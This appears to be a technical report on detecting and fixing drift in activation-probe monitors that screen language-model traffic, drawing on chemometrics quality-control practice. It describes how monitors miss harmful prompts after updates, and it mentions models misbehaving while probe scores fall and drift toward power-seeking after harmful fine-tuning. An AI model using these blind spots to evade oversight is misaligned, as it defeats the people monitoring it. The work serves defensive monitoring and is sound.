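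But the training examples can be shorter than the transcripts. Goodfire first found the internal signal for cheating by taking a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples, and reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data. If that holds for other behaviours, a lab can keep a set of short synthetic examples and run them through each new model.

When Google trained probes to detect cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The long prompts had up to a million tokens, and their activations didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a million-token prompt produces about 8 GB of activations at one layer.

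| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained without long prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |

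An attention probe takes a learned weighted average over all tokens. When Kramár and colleagues trained one without long prompts, it missed most of the attacks hidden in long ones. The rolling-window version averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result, so the rest of a long prompt can't dilute a short attack. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, produced a probe with a similar design. Neither probe needed long training prompts, and both did almost as well as the one trained with them.

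Google's results suggest that a better probe design can avoid most of the 22-fold increase, which weakens the case for transferring a probe instead of retraining it. Transfer is also largely untested for these more complex probes, because the main transfer studies moved simple linear ones. In principle, a lab could merge a linear map into the first layer of a more complex probe, but the map would have to be accurate at every token of a very long prompt.

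### Where transfer still pays

Alpman and Altun recommend transfer when a company has deleted the labeled text, when privacy or compliance rules forbid moving it from where it is stored, or when it belongs to an outside vendor.

The vendor case could be common. A company that sells a monitor that detects cyberattacks may not want to give customers its attack prompts, and a customer may not want to give the vendor its fine-tuned model. With transfer, the vendor can send the probe's weights, 600 neutral sentences and the old model's activations on them. The customer can then fit the rotation without seeing the attack prompts.

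Providers that host many fine-tuned models for customers can save computing too, because one map works for every probe that reads the same layer. Suppose a provider runs 20 monitors on 500 fine-tuned versions of one base model, and each monitor has its own 1,000 labeled prompts. Retraining every probe takes 10 million model runs, while fitting one map per version on 600 prompts takes 300,000. At a tenth of a cent per run, retraining costs $10,000 and mapping costs $300. But $10,000 isn't much for a company of that size, and retraining is the safer choice for important monitors.

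Speed is a weaker argument for moving a probe instead of retraining it. A lab has its own new model before the public does, so it can retrain the probes before release. A company that wants to use another developer's model on the day it comes out has less time, but retraining is still quick if the company has labels. If it has none, it can use a moved probe until someone has labeled new prompts.

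A text classifier doesn't need refitting when the model changes, but small ones are poor substitutes for moved probes. The two that Alpman and Altun trained had an AUC of 0.76 on a set of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, compared with 0.95 for moved probes. The classifiers flagged 22% and 43% of 100 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, while the moved probe flagged none. Adding 100 harmless words to a prompt cut one classifier's recall by 84 percentage points and the moved probe's by 3.

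Large language models are much better classifiers, as Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show. Kramár and colleagues warn that screening all traffic with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost. Many companies could afford that for the few hours it takes to retrain and test a probe.

### What the labs have published

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published designs in which probes screen everything and a slower classifier that uses more compute examines what the probes flag. Google's and Anthropic's designs are meant to detect misuse by users, while OpenAI's is meant to detect misbehaviour by its own models.

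| Lab | What the probes look for | What they read | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cyberattack requests | The user's input, at one middle layer | A language model, for uncertain cases |
| Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Input and reply, at all layers | A language model |
| OpenAI | Misaligned or unauthorized behaviour by agents | Every token the model generates | A model-based reviewer, then further automated investigation |

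In Google's design, the probe has two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Some combinations did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini products.

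The LessWrong digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares Google's paper with one from Anthropic in the same month. It notes that Anthropic's system did well when testers tried to break it, but that Google chose a harder problem, since requests for cyberattacks closely resemble legitimate security work. Anthropic's system reads all layers, which makes realignment harder. For a model with 32 layers, a regression that predicts the old probe's scores would have about 32 times as many unknowns as it would with a single layer.

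OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes are the first layer, called Layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. According to the forum post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes check every token as the model generates it and pass on anything concerning.

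Adding a language model as a second stage reduces the harm from a stale probe but doesn't eliminate it. The language model reads text, so it stays accurate when the guarded model changes, but it only sees the prompts that the probe passes on. In the earlier worked example, where harmful prompts score three standard deviations above harmless ones on average, a probe that passes on the top 8% of harmless prompts also passes on about 94% of harmful ones. If an update lowers all scores by one standard deviation, roughly the shift that Shire and Kim's results suggest for one Mistral update, only 72% of harmful prompts reach the second stage. With a probe working alone, and its threshold set before the update to give a 1% false-positive rate, the share of harmful prompts caught would fall from 75% to 37%.

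OpenAI evaluates its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors. A lab could repeat any of these for a new model. However, the recorded incidents are transcripts from an older model, and a probe may give a different score when the new model reads about another model's misconduct than when the new model itself misbehaves.

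The main text of Kramár and colleagues' paper explains how to design and train a probe, but not how Google refits or rechecks one for a new version of Gemini. Retraining would be the natural choice, since Google has the labeled prompts, many of them curated by security experts, and already trains probes in bulk. The team trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points to find the best one, and AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

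## How can a lab detect that a monitor has drifted?

A lab can keep a fixed set of prompts, run them through the model after every update and compare the probe's new scores with the old ones. When Shire and Kim rescored harmless prompts this way, they detected more than 90% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The lab also needs labeled harmful prompts to find out whether the monitor now misses more of them, and the number of alerts in live traffic is a poor measure of how many it misses.

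### Why alert counts hide missed prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. An update then rotates the signal by 30 degrees, as in the earlier example, and recall falls from 75% to 61%. True alerts drop from 75 to 61 a day, among about 10,000 false ones.

If each harmless prompt has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the daily number of alarms varies by about 100 by chance. The lab would need about 460 days of counts to detect a drop of 14 alarms a day at three standard errors. Real traffic also changes with weekdays, holidays and new products, which makes the drop even harder to detect.

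Confirmed alerts are more informative. If a person or a language model checks every flagged prompt, the lab will count about 525 true alerts per week before the update and 427 after it. That drop is too large to be chance, but it could also have happened because fewer people attempted misuse that week.

Alert counts change when an update shifts all the scores. After the Mistral update that halved recall, alerts at a service with a million prompts a day would have fallen from about 10,000 to about 600, which a busy review team might take for good news. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* points out that a frozen probe's score can also fall while the model keeps misbehaving. A sudden fall in alerts therefore deserves as much attention as a sudden rise.

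### Control charts

Laboratories that test grain and feed run two routine checks, set out in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Animal Feeding Stuffs, Cereals and Milled Cereal Products* (2023), which is identical to the international standard ISO 12099. At least once a day, a technician measures a stable control sample to see whether the instrument's reading has changed, so the technician doesn't need to know the sample's true protein content. The laboratory also compares infrared results with reference analyses, on at least 20 samples at first and then 5 to 10 a week.

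The control sample reveals a faulty instrument. The reference analyses can also reveal that the grain has changed, for instance because this year's crop differs from the samples in the calibration set. For a monitor, an updated model is like a faulty instrument, and a change in what users write is like a new crop.

The laboratory plots the results on a control chart, which has a central line at the expected value, warning limits two standard deviations above and below it, and action limits at three. *Handbook of Internal Quality Control* (Magnusson, Hovind and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from water analysis, in which a control solution averages 59.2 micrograms of zinc per litre with a standard deviation of 4%. The warning limits are therefore 54.5 and 63.9, and the action limits are 52.1 and 66.3.

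They recommend that a laboratory stop reporting results if a control value falls outside an action limit, or if two of three consecutive values fall between the warning and action limits on the same side. The laboratory should then repeat, if possible, every analysis since the last acceptable control value. An AI lab that finds its monitor has drifted could likewise rescreen the traffic since the last check the monitor passed, if it still has the text.

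When nothing is wrong, these two rules raise a false alarm in about 0.54% of checks. This matters for a lab with many monitors, because the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 10.3% with 20 independent charts.

Charts are slow to reveal small drifts. If the average moves by one standard deviation, each check has only about a 7% chance of raising the alarm, so the laboratory would need about 14 checks on average to notice. Also raising the alarm after nine values in a row on the same side of the centre line helps catch these drifts sooner. In a Bureau of Indian Standards chart for fat in cereals, no value crossed an action limit, but values 14 to 22 all lay on the same side, so the calibration needed a bias correction. If values often cross the warning limits without any trend, the limits are probably too narrow, and constantly adjusting the calibration won't help.

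A fixed set of prompts needs a different kind of limit, because its scores hardly vary unless the model changes. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value at any layer. Limits based on so little variation would be so close to the central line that nearly every update would cross them. Magnusson and colleagues describe target limits, which a laboratory derives from the accuracy its customers need. An AI lab could, for example, act whenever the false-positive rate doubles.

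Statistical limits suit prompts from live traffic better, because those prompts differ every day. If a lab scores 10,000 random prompts a day and 1% normally exceed the threshold, it should expect about 100 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone. Action limits three standard deviations from the mean are then 70 and 130 alerts. Real traffic varies more than chance alone would predict. Magnusson and colleagues recommend collecting at least 60 values over a year before fixing the limits, because a shorter period usually misses some of the normal variation. Many language models don't stay in service unchanged for a year, so a lab may have to use provisional limits.

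### Rescoring stored prompts

Shire and Kim tested the equivalent of the daily control sample. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the mean and standard deviation of the scores to estimate how the false-positive rate had changed:

estimated change = share of the new bell curve above the threshold / share of the old one above it

Suppose the scores on harmless inputs used to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with the threshold at 2.33. After the update they have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.3) / 1.1 = 1.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.2%.

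The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved. The table compares it with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. A combination counts as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate prompts actually doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
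| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Duan's AUC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new distributions of scores. It gave false alarms in almost half of the undamaged cases, probably because it is also sensitive to changes far below the threshold.

Counting the prompts above the threshold works about as well as the estimate, but it isn't exact either. Of 1,000 stored prompts, only about ten score above a 1% threshold, so whether the rate seems to have doubled can depend on a handful of them. A lab could also chart several percentiles of the harmless scores, such as the 50th, 90th and 99th. If all three rise by the same amount, the scores have shifted, and if the gaps between them grow, the scores have stretched.

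The stored prompts should include harmless ones that sound alarming. After an update from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged typical harmless prompts 1.2 times as often as before, but it flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. The lab should also check for drift at the threshold it actually uses. Shire and Kim found damage in 11 of their 18 main comparisons at a 1% false-positive rate, but in only 6 at 5%.

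A lab needs a set of labeled harmful prompts to measure how many the monitor catches, because harmless prompts can't show this. In the earlier example, a monitor tested on 200 labeled harmful prompts would flag about 150 before the update and about 122 after it. The lab would see this loss immediately, whereas it could take more than a year to show up in the alert count. The set should cover every category of harm, because an update can lower the scores for one category while the overall figures hardly change. Shire and Kim produced this fault deliberately and found that 47 to 99 labeled prompts per category were enough to expose it, although they designed the check after seeing the fault.

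Chemists keep control material separate from calibration material. Magnusson and colleagues warn that if a laboratory prepares both from the same stock solution, an error in that solution will go unnoticed. For the same reason, a lab shouldn't check a monitor with prompts it used to train the probe or to fit a realignment map.

A fixed set also becomes outdated as users find new kinds of misuse, so the lab needs some fresh labels from live traffic. A random sample of that traffic would contain almost no harmful prompts. The Bureau of Indian Standards suggests dividing the range of concentrations into segments and choosing samples at random within each. A lab could divide the range of probe scores in the same way and label extra prompts from just below the threshold. It would still have to label some low-scoring prompts, because a stale probe can give harmful prompts very low scores.

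### T-squared and Q

Chemists can also check whether each new spectrum resembles those in the calibration set. They use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the calibration spectra vary. Let P be the matrix with these directions as its columns, and x a new spectrum minus the calibration average. The coordinates of x along the directions are t = Pᵀx, and the remainder is e = x − Pt. Two statistics then measure how unusual the spectrum is:

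T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

Q = e₁² + e₂² + …

Here λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the calibration spectra along each direction. Hotelling's T-squared (T²) measures how far the spectrum lies from the average within the space of the calibration spectra, and the Q residual measures how far it lies outside that space. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes Q as an indicator of new events that break the usual correlations between measurements.

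Suppose a spectrum has two readings that normally rise and fall together, so the calibration spectra vary only along the direction (1, 1), with a variance of 4. T² then exceeds 6.6 for about 1% of normal samples.

| Spectrum minus the average | T² | Q | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | 0 | Extreme sample with a normal pattern |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | The readings no longer move together |
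| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | Ordinary sample, or an average one with a baseline error |

T² rises, for example, when a sample is much wetter than those in the calibration set or after a large change in gain. Q rises when a wavelength shift, a loss of resolution or an unfamiliar ingredient changes the pattern of the readings. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using both together. But in the last row, neither statistic detects an instrument fault that adds 1 to both readings, even though the fault may make every protein value wrong. Neither uses the protein value, so detecting a change in the relationship between spectrum and protein requires reference analyses.

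A lab would apply this to a monitor by finding the main directions of the old model's activations on harmless prompts, then calculating T² and Q for the new model's activations. A rotation would move many activations out of the space spanned by those directions and raise Q.

Using T² and Q to detect stale probes is only a proposal, and it would probably raise many false alarms. Both respond to changes in any direction, including those that don't affect the probe's score. When Shire and Kim briefly trained a model on general instructions, the average activation moved almost entirely in such directions, so T² or Q could easily have raised an alarm even though the probe's average score barely changed.

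Other general measures can miss damage to a monitor. Shire and Kim also tried centred kernel alignment, which compares two models' activations on the same prompts and equals 1 if they differ only by a rotation, a shift and a single scaling factor. The score between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the monitor's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

T² and Q may be more useful for spotting individual prompts that differ from anything in the probe's training set. The Bureau of Indian Standards treats results for outlying spectra as unreliable and suggests choosing some of those samples for reference analysis. Similarly, a lab could have a language model check outlying prompts, whatever their probe score. *OperAItor* (2026), a system that uses AI agents to run chemical processes, confirms a fault only when T² or Q exceeds its limit three times in a row.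 A lab would have to set its own alarm rule, because consecutive prompts usually come from different users and are unrelated.

| Chemists' check | Version for a monitor | Tested on language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily control sample | Rescore stored harmless prompts after each update | Yes, by Shire and Kim |
| Comparison with reference analyses | Rescore labeled prompts after each update | Yes, by Duan and by Shire and Kim |
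| Weekly reference analyses of new samples | Label some live traffic regularly | Proposal |
| Control chart | Chart percentiles of harmless scores | Proposal |
| T² and Q | Calculate both on activations | Proposal |

### Predicting which monitors to check first

A lab with many monitors and many model versions may want to check the riskiest combinations first. Duan trained a predictor to rank the cells of the staleness benchmark by how much AUC they would lose. The predictor uses only information available before the monitor is tested on the updated model, such as the type of update, what the monitor detects, the layer, the probe's original AUC and the distance between the two classes' average activations.

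Much of the change can be guessed from past averages, since personal-information monitors usually do badly after fine-tuning and quantization is usually harmless. Duan therefore compared the predictor with eight lookup tables that give the average loss in similar cells, such as those with the same update and layer, and tested how well each one ranked cells from a group left out of the training data. The results table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

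| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had set a margin of 0.05 as the standard for success. The predictor met it in three of the four tests but failed on unseen models, which is the case a lab faces when it replaces its model. The benchmark had only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and rank cells for the other. The margin for unseen monitors is small enough that luck may have contributed, because each figure is the best result from several kinds of predictor and four sets of features.

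The ranking could still save work. If a lab can check only 30% of the cells, choosing them with the predictor finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than choosing them with the simpler rankings. But a low predicted risk doesn't show that a monitor works. The predictor estimates changes in AUC, so it could rank a monitor as safe even though its threshold no longer fits. Duan describes it as "triage, not certification". A lab with a handful of monitors has little use for the ranking, since it can easily rescore a few thousand prompts for all of them.

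### Has the model's behaviour changed?

When a probe for the model's own misconduct gives lower scores, the probe may be stale or the model may be behaving better. Testing the model's behaviour directly can help to show which is true. Kaplan (2026) developed such a test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Dispositions here are a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

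One part of the test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model turns down resources beyond what its task needs. Each question comes in six wordings, and another language model labels the answers. A model's answers vary from run to run, so Kaplan first measured this noise by asking the same model the same questions twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds.

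Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on, and 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on and 75% of the advice harmful, Qwen's share of aligned answers was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30.4 points lower. A lab should test with reasoning both on and off.

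The model's activations had changed too. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, a reading for power-seeking moved 71% of the way to the level it reached when all the advice was harmful. But training on correct advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful advice then did, without making the model's behaviour worse. A change in an internal reading is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison model that has had similar but harmless training.

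Kaplan didn't test deployed monitors. A behavioural test of this size also can't measure rare misconduct. A lab would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version of the model to distinguish a misconduct rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

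## What tests should a transferred monitor pass before it is used?

Before relying on a transferred monitor, a lab should test it on labeled prompts that nobody used to build it. On the new model, the monitor should catch nearly as many harmful prompts as the old monitor did at the same false-positive rate. The lab should decide in advance how large a drop in recall it will accept. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 harmful prompts. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.

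### What the chemists' standards require

ASTM, an international standards organization, publishes the most general rules in its *Standard Practice for Validation of Empirically Derived Multivariate Calibrations* (E2617, 2017). E2617 calls for a new validation whenever someone puts a calibration into service or revises it. The result applies only to the individual measuring system and the kinds of samples tested. E2617 recommends at least 20 validation samples, covering the whole range expected in use. The user must set the acceptance limits before the test.

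A companion standard, ASTM E1655, *Standard Practices for Infrared Multivariate Quantitative Analysis* (2017), covers the validity of a calibration when chemists first develop it and leaves later checks to other documents. ASTM reapproved the 2017 texts of both E2617 and E1655 in 2024.

Drug makers also follow USP's *〈1039〉 Chemometrics*, a chapter of the US pharmacopeia, the official collection of drug standards. It covers calibrations that predict a quantity and those that sort samples into classes. USP has proposed a major revision of the version that became official in May 2020, citing advances in machine learning and AI.

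The standard for food and feed is ISO 12099:2017, which ISO confirmed in 2023. Besides the daily and weekly checks in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it contains three statistical tests that a laboratory can apply directly.

### Three tests for a calibration

The laboratory analyses at least 20 new samples with both the infrared instrument and the reference method. For each sample, the error is the reference value minus the infrared value. The bias is the average error, and the standard error of prediction (SEP) is the standard deviation of the errors.

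The bias test treats a bias as real if it is larger than

t × SEP / √n

where n is the number of samples and t comes from a statistical table. For 20 samples and 95% confidence, t is 2.09. If the SEP is 0.3 points of protein, the limit is 0.14 points.

A second test checks whether the calibration is less precise on new samples than on those used to build it. The typical error on the original samples is the standard error of calibration (SEC), and the calibration passes if

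SEP ≤ SEC × √F

Here F is the largest ratio between the two squared errors that chance would normally produce. If the chemist built the calibration from 111 samples using 10 PLS sums and tests it on 20 new samples, √F is 1.30, so the SEP may be up to 30% larger than the SEC. The standard recommends replacing the SEC with the error from cross-validation, because the SEC often underestimates the error on new samples.

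The slope test fits a line, reference value = a + b × infrared value, and checks whether b differs from 1:

t = |b − 1| × s_pred × √(n − 1) / s_res

where s_pred is the standard deviation of the infrared values and s_res measures how far the points scatter around the line. With 20 samples, an s_pred of 2 and an s_res of 1, a slope of 1.2 gives a t of 1.7 and passes, because the limit is again 2.09. A slope of 1.3 gives 2.6 and fails. A laboratory that corrects the slope should then test the calibration on another independent set.

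A monitor gives a yes-or-no answer, and E2617 has separate measures for yes-or-no calibrations that a lab can use unchanged. The "Positive Fraction Identified" is the share of positive samples (those with the property being tested for) that the calibration correctly identifies, which is recall. The "Negative Fraction Identified" is the share of negative samples that it correctly identifies, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

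### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A calibration fails the bias test only if its bias is statistically significant. With fewer samples, a bias is harder to detect, so the test is easier to pass. With an SEP of 0.3, the limit is 0.14 points for 20 samples but 0.37 points for five. The slope of 1.2 that passed above would also cause sizeable errors, since a sample that reads 4 points above the average would really be 4.8 points above it.

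ASTM E2617 distinguishes statistical from practical significance. A bias can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a bias is large enough to matter but isn't statistically significant, the standard treats the calibration as too imprecise for the user's requirement.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the monitor. The lab first sets a margin, the largest loss it will accept, such as 5 points of recall. The monitor passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. (Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test, because an improvement of any size is welcome.)

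The most efficient way to measure the loss is to give both monitors the same n harmful prompts, each through its own model. Let m be the number that only the old monitor catches and k the number that only the new one catches. Then

loss of recall = (m − k) / n

standard error = √(m + k − (m − k)²/n) / n

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the loss. The table shows three possible results.

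| Harmful prompts | Caught only by old monitor | Caught only by new monitor | Loss of recall | 95% interval for the loss | Significant difference? | Loss shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 2 | 10 points | −1 to 21 points | No | No |
| 500 | 15 | 10 | 1 point | −1 to 3 points | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 300 | 200 | 1 point | 0.6 to 1.4 points | Yes | Yes |

A lab that tested only for a significant difference would approve the monitor in the first row, which may have lost 21 points of recall, and reject the one in the last row, which has lost at most about 1.4 points.

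ISO 12099 warns that its F-test can't compare two calibrations on the same samples, because the test needs two independent sets. The formula above is for shared prompts, which make the result more precise. If each monitor in the second row had its own 500 prompts, the interval would run from about −3 to 5 points.

The margin should depend on how much harm a missed prompt could do. For a service that receives 100 harmful prompts a day, losing 5 points of recall means missing five more each day. Small losses can also add up over updates. A monitor that loses 4 points in each of five updates falls from 90% recall to 70%, even though each loss is within a 5-point margin. The lab therefore also needs a minimum recall, such as 85%, that stays the same for every version.

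A lab that has retired the old model can still make the comparison if it stored the old monitor's scores on the test prompts.

### How many prompts does the test need?

To measure a recall of about r to within d with 95% confidence, a lab needs roughly

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

harmful prompts. For r = 0.9 and d = 0.05, that is 138.

| Expected recall | Prompts needed for ±5 points | Prompts needed for ±2 points |
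|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 2,401 |
| 75% | 288 | 1,801 |
| 90% | 138 | 864 |

The chemists' minimum of 20 samples is too small for a monitor. A harmful prompt provides less information than a protein measurement because it shows only whether the monitor caught it, not how far off the calibration is. With 20 harmful prompts, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Even 138 prompts may be too few for a pass-or-fail decision. Suppose the lab requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 85%, and the monitor's true recall is 90%. The measured recall will be below 90% about half the time, and the monitor will then fail. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes about 280 prompts.

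False-positive rates are much smaller than recall, so they require more prompts. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n harmless prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor's true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 prompts is just under 5%. A lab that sees none in 3,000 prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If the lab sees one false alarm, it needs about 4,750 prompts in total to reach the same conclusion, and if it sees two, about 6,300.

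Testing exactly 3,000 prompts can fail a monitor that meets the limit, though. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through without a false alarm only 22% of the time. With 20,000 prompts, the lab could allow up to 12 false alarms, and the same monitor would pass 79% of the time.

Harmless prompts are easy to find because almost all traffic is harmless. But if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 20,000 will contain about two harmful ones, so someone has to read the flagged prompts before counting them as false alarms.

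### Setting the new threshold

A lab should set the threshold with one group of harmless prompts and measure the false-positive rate with another. Both groups should resemble the traffic the monitor will screen. When Alpman and Altun set their threshold on prompts from another domain, the false-positive rate reached 31% instead of the intended 5%.

They then set thresholds with XSTest's own 250 safe prompts. They randomly split the prompts in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The results are medians over all 30 transfers.

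| Target false-positive rate | Typical rate on the other half | Rate exceeded in 5% of splits | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 70% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 81% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 17.1% | 90% |

Typical false alarm rates are close to the targets, but an unlucky choice of prompts can double them or worse. Some of this spread comes from the test half, which also had only 125 prompts. The rest comes from the threshold, which depends on only about six of the 125 prompts used to set it at the 5% target, and on one or two at the 1% target.

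With so few prompts, a more cautious threshold lowers recall. Alpman and Altun also tried a stricter rule, which sets the threshold for a 1% target at the highest of the 125 scores. The typical false-positive rate fell to zero, but recall fell from 70% to 48%. With 10,000 harmless prompts, about 100 would score above a 1% threshold, and the true false-positive rate would usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

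The lab has to measure a transferred monitor's recall separately, using harmful prompts, because hitting the target false-positive rate is no evidence that the monitor works. A threshold placed above 95% of harmless scores gives about 5% false alarms on similar prompts even if the scores are random. In Alpman and Altun's test, transferred logistic probes caught far fewer unsafe prompts than transferred difference-of-means probes, but their false-positive rates were almost the same (5.3% and 5.0%).

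### Testing each kind of harm

A monitor can have high overall recall and still fail badly on one kind of harm. If it covers ten equally common kinds and catches 94% of nine of them but only 54% of the tenth, its overall recall is 90%. ASTM allows users to set different limits for different parts of a calibration's range. A lab could likewise require higher recall for biological weapons than for spam.

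If a monitor's recall is about 90%, measuring it to within 5 points in each of ten categories would take about 1,380 harmful prompts in total. A smaller test can still expose large failures. If the monitor catches all 20 harmful prompts in a category, the lab can be 95% confident that its recall there is at least 86%.

As with control charts, running more tests means more failures by chance. If a monitor works well in ten categories, but each has a 5% chance of failing its test anyway, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail. The lab can retest that category with fresh prompts, since the same prompts would only repeat the result. Ignoring the failure would defeat the purpose of the test.

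Besides checking the monitor's results for each category, the lab should separately check its results on prompts in other languages, on any format that users commonly send, and on long prompts, where some of Google's probes missed most attacks.

The European Medicines Agency tells firms to keep a "change management test" for procedures that identify materials, with at least two sets of samples that are especially important to tell apart. If the procedure can no longer separate them after a change, the firm has to validate it again in full. For a monitor, the two sets could be XSTest's unsafe prompts and their safe counterparts. A lab could run this small test first and skip the larger evaluation if the monitor clearly fails.

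### Running both monitors on live traffic

Test prompts never match real traffic perfectly, so a lab should also run the old and new monitors side by side for a while, giving each incoming prompt to both models and comparing what the monitors flag. This takes extra computing, but the old model only has to process the prompts, without generating replies.

The lab can find out which monitor catches more harmful prompts by checking only the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose each monitor flags 70,000 prompts in a week, and 56,000 of these are flagged by both. That leaves 14,000 flagged only by the old monitor and 14,000 only by the new one. If a language model and human reviewers find 80 harmful prompts in the old monitor's group and 30 in the new monitor's group, the new monitor has caught 50 fewer. The lab doesn't need to know how many harmful prompts arrived that week.

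The comparison can't reveal harmful prompts that both monitors miss, because two instruments can agree and both be wrong. Spectroscopy's *One Real Challenge That Still Remains in Applied Chemometrics* (2020) describes an experiment with two spectrometers of the same model. Their results agreed just as well when chemists fitted the calibration to random numbers as when they used real reference values. A realigned probe can likewise agree with the old one by repeating its mistakes, which only labeled prompts can reveal.

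### Which changes need approval?

Drug regulators treat some changes to a calibration differently from others. FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) bases the US rules on how much the change could affect the analytical procedure and how much the procedure matters for the drug's quality.

| Possible effect on drug quality | Small effect on the procedure | Medium effect | Large effect |
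|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal record only | Annual report | 30-day notice |
| High | Annual report | 30-day notice | Approval in advance |

A firm can repair an instrument without telling the regulator if the calibration stays the same. It can also add a few spectra, or update software after verifying that the predictions are as good as before. If a procedure decides whether finished drugs can be sold, the firm can report small adjustments to it in the annual report, as long as the new validation limits are at least as strict as the old ones.

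If the firm builds a new calibration from new samples for testing raw materials, it has to file a notice that takes effect after 30 days. If replacing the analyzer used to release finished drugs requires a new calibration, the firm normally has to wait for approval. FDA may accept a lower reporting category if the acceptance limits are equivalent to the approved ones.

European firms have similar freedom within the approved scope of a procedure. They can replace lamps, upgrade software and add samples within the calibrated range, but EMA expects them to revalidate and document each change. They need approval to extend the range or use the procedure for another drug.

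EMA also requires a "comparability protocol" for moving a calibration to another instrument, whether the firm corrects the existing calibration mathematically or builds a new one. The protocol must include justified criteria for success. A firm that expects such a move can submit the protocol with its original application, before the second instrument is in use.

AI labs could borrow this approach by agreeing on the test prompts, margin and minimum recall before the new model exists, so that nobody can relax the limits after seeing a disappointing result. They could also use FDA's two questions to decide how much testing a monitor needs. The review should be stricter for a monitor that blocks requests on its own than for one that only adds information to another check, and stricter after replacing the model than after repairing a server.

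### What to record

FDA expects firms to keep a calibration for as long as it helps them to evaluate how it performed and which products they released with it. An AI lab has a similar need. If it discovers months later that a monitor was missing attacks, it has to know which version screened which traffic. Besides the settings and probe details that the lab saved from the old model, the record for each transferred monitor should therefore include:

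- the exact versions of both models, and any settings that differ between them
- the moved probe's weights, offset and threshold, and the method used to move it
- the prompts used to fit the map, set the threshold and run the tests, with the source of their labels
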